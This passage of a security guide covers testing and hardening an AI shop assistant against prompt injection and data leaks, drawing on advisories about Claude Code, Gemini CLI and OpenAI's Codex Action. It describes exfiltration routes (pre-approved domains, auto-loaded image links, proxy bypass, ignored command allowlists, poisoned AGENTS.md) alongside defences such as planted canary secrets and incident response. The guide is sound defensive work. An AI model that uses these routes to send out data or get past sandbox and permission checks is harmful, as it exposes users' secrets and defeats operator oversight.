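Anthropic fixed Meged's findings over several rounds and paid a bounty for each. He says each patch closed the specific hole, but he also learned from it where to look next. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) contains Anthropic's advisory on a related flaw, published on 17 June. Claude Code's web tool pre-approved every page on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. An attacker who got text into the context could send out files, environment variables or command output through requests to that site. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163.

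Google's advisory of 24 April, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), gives the maximum severity score of 10.0 to flaws in its agent Gemini CLI. When the agent ran unattended, it automatically trusted its working folder and loaded settings from it, even if a stranger had submitted the contents. In a mode that skips approval requests, it also ignored the operator's detailed list of permitted commands. An operator who checked only the settings would have seen a strict list, so finding this second flaw required trying a forbidden command.

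Google now requires operators to trust a folder explicitly before the agent loads that folder's settings, and it enforces the list of commands in that mode. According to the advisory, users should review their workflows, and some may fail silently after the update. An operator should therefore check after a security fix that permitted calls still work and that forbidden ones fail.

At OpenAI, one stage of a job could change an instruction file called AGENTS.md, which a later stage would read as trusted. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as an untrusted input. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* advises operators to run Codex as the last step of a job so that no later step inherits unexpected changes.

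Novee has a commercial interest in showing that such testing is necessary, but Google and Anthropic credit it in their advisories for reporting flaws. The claim that any organisation using the defaults has the same exposure is less certain. For example, only people with write access to a repository can start OpenAI's action by default, so an outsider couldn't trigger it just by filing a bug report. However, the action's sample workflow posts Codex's final message on the proposed change without checking it first. An operator who copies that example and lets more people start it should add a check before the message is posted.

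GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says its agentic workflows don't trust agents by default, particularly when the agents read untrusted inputs. According to an overview by htekdev, the system holds every write the agent proposes and checks it with fixed filters and a security model before separate jobs with limited permissions carry it out. An attacker could fool the security model but would also have to get past the fixed filters and the permissions.

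The tester can look for the same problem at the shop by following every output to its next use. For example, a refund's reference number might go into an email, and a note about a complaint might go into memory. At each step, the tester asks who can now read the output and whether the next program will treat it as an instruction.

### Searching for planted secrets

Fake secrets help an operator find leak routes that aren't on the list. The Dragos experiment used them to catch thieves at outside companies, but an operator can also search its own systems for them. If it plants a different fake secret in each place, a match shows where the leak began.

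| What the shop plants | Where it belongs | What a match elsewhere suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A fake payment key | The broker | The broker printed the key or returned it in a reply |
| An invented address for Ben | The order database and Ben's own sessions | An access check failed, or users share a memory or cache |
| A unique phrase in a staff document | The staff's document index | The customer search covers too many documents |
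| A unique phrase in a test email | The context for that email | The harness saved the text or failed to clear the context |

The shop then runs a day's worth of ordinary tasks in a test copy of the system, including some designed to fail, because keys often leak through error messages and forgotten debugging lines. Afterwards, the tester searches the full contexts the harness sent to the model, along with the traces, saved memories, tool arguments and replies. Checking only the replies isn't enough, since the model may have received Ben's address without mentioning it.

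The search also has to cover files that the harness itself writes. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* describes a study of Claude Code's settings files by Apiiro, an application security company. When a developer approves a command and chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password in it. Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files, including a production database password and an administrator's cloud key.

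This leak also comes from reasonable decisions. The developer wants fewer interruptions, so the harness saves the command to a file, and then someone uploads the project. A Claude Code setting on the developer's computer is meant to keep the file out of uploads, but it isn't copied with the project to another machine. In 539 of 1,105 repositories with exposed real secrets, Claude had coauthored the commit that changed the file. Anthropic says it is looking into ways to prevent this.

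Apiiro also found that common scanning programs often missed these secrets, because a password in a command can look like an ordinary word. A tester who planted the password knows what to search for, and should also search for common encodings of it, such as Base64. The search could still miss a secret that the model has paraphrased or split up.

The shop can't search the logs of its model provider. There, it has to rely on canary tokens, with the limits described earlier.

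### Looking inside the sandbox

The tester also needs to search inside the sandbox for real credentials, using the same rights as the agent. ZenML's demonstration lets readers inspect both containers while it runs, and only the proxy's environment contains the wiki token. Finding it there confirms that the token exists and that the search can recognise it.

The demonstration can search for "wiki" because its dummy token is "wiki-token". A real token may contain no recognisable word, so searching for its exact value is safer. The tester should also examine files, git's settings and any other programs whose data the agent's account can read. According to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*, the Gemini CLI flaw exposed credentials in the environment of the program that had started the agent. Inspecting only the agent's own environment would have missed them.

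A restriction on one kind of access may not cover another. The "read-only" safety setting in OpenAI's Codex GitHub Action stops Codex from changing files or using the network, but Codex still runs with elevated privileges, so OpenAI warns operators not to rely on that setting alone to protect secrets. The default setting removes Codex's ability to act as the machine's administrator, which protects secrets held in memory.

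### Trying the exits and the second customer

To test a blocked exit, the shop can set up a harmless web server that records every request it receives. The tester first contacts the server from an ordinary computer to make sure the recording works, then tries to reach it from the sandbox, both through the proxy and directly. A refused connection is a different result from a refused login. In ZenML's demonstration, the agent can bypass the proxy and reach the wiki directly, but the wiki rejects the request because the request has no token. That protects the wiki's pages, but it wouldn't stop data from leaving if the agent could reach an attacker's server the same way. ZenML recommends that real systems restrict the agent's network and make the service reachable only through the proxy.

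The tester should also put an image link and an ordinary link to the test server in an answer, then open that answer in every program that customers or staff use. If a request arrives before anyone clicks, the program loads images or previews automatically. The tester has to check permitted destinations as carefully as blocked ones, including who can publish there and who can see what arrives, because the Hugging Face flaw involved a site on the approved list.

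To check the separation between the shop's customers, the tester logs in as the invented Ana and looks for Ben's planted address through every route, including document search, memory and cached answers. Ana and Ben should ask nearly identical questions, because that is when a search or cache is most likely to confuse them. They should also take turns quickly on the same server, which might reveal a database connection that still carries the previous customer's identity. The tester then repeats everything with the accounts swapped, in case the software protects only one of them.

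### What a passed benchmark shows

A benchmark result can help the shop choose a model. If one model resists far more attacks than another on the same test, the shop's other safeguards will probably have to stop fewer attacks. Repeating the benchmark after an update can also show whether the new version has become easier to manipulate.

The result can't show how much damage a successful attack would do at the shop, because a benchmark has its own tools, data and permissions. FIDES's perfect score on AgentDojo, for example, depended on labels that the researchers had based on the benchmark's attacks. Meged says that in every case he found, prompt injection only delivered the attack, and the flaws were in the harness. A test of the model alone wouldn't have found those flaws.

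Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty about the success rate. If none of *n* independent attacks succeeds, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 failed attacks, the true success rate could still be about 1%, or around ten successes in 1,000 hostile emails. This estimate assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test, so 1% isn't a limit for attackers who adapt their messages to the defence.

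The reach test has a different weakness. It covers only the routes someone thought to list. A test that left out previews would have missed the one that leaked chats from ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. This is a good reason for the shop to have outsiders attack the system, a practice called red teaming. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended regular red teaming of agents, and A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* says the May guidance calls for it throughout a system's life. The shop can run its scripts after every change to a tool, setting or harness version, and save the more expensive red teaming for larger changes.

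### Responding to a leak

If the shop finds its real payment key in a trace, it should first revoke the key with the payment provider, because a thief may already have a copy that works without the assistant. OpenAI tells operators to replace keys immediately if they suspect that logs or output have exposed them, so the shop shouldn't wait for proof of theft. Genuine refunds will stop until the broker has a new key, but the shop should find the cause before supplying one.

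The next step is to stop the session, along with any scheduled tasks and other agents it started. If the attacker manipulated the assistant but never obtained the key, this cuts off their access. The harness should keep the session's context and tool calls somewhere the agent can't change, so the shop can work out what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends automated responses that are approved in advance, narrow and reversible. Suspending one session when someone uses a planted secret would fit.

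The shop then looks for copies of the key in its traces, backups, memories, settings files and outgoing messages. It also asks the model provider and any router to delete theirs. The old key no longer works, but the copies show how far the leak spread and which customer records may have leaked by the same route. The payment provider's log can show whether anyone used the key before the shop revoked it.

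If hostile text caused the leak, the shop has to remove that text before the assistant starts again, or the same attack could happen with the new key. Parts of the text may remain in a note, a scheduled task or a skill even after the original email is deleted, so the shop should treat everything the assistant saved after reading the email as suspect. If the shop can't trace those entries, it can restore the memory from a backup made before the email arrived, but it will lose the useful notes made since.

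Finally, the shop tells the people affected which details leaked, when, and what they can do about it. If Ben's address and order reached a stranger, for instance, he should be wary of messages that mention his lamp. The shop may have to start this step before the search is over, because British data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to rehearse their response plans. The shop could do so by leaving a fake payment key in a trace and timing how long its staff take to find it, revoke it and work out whose records were in the same context.
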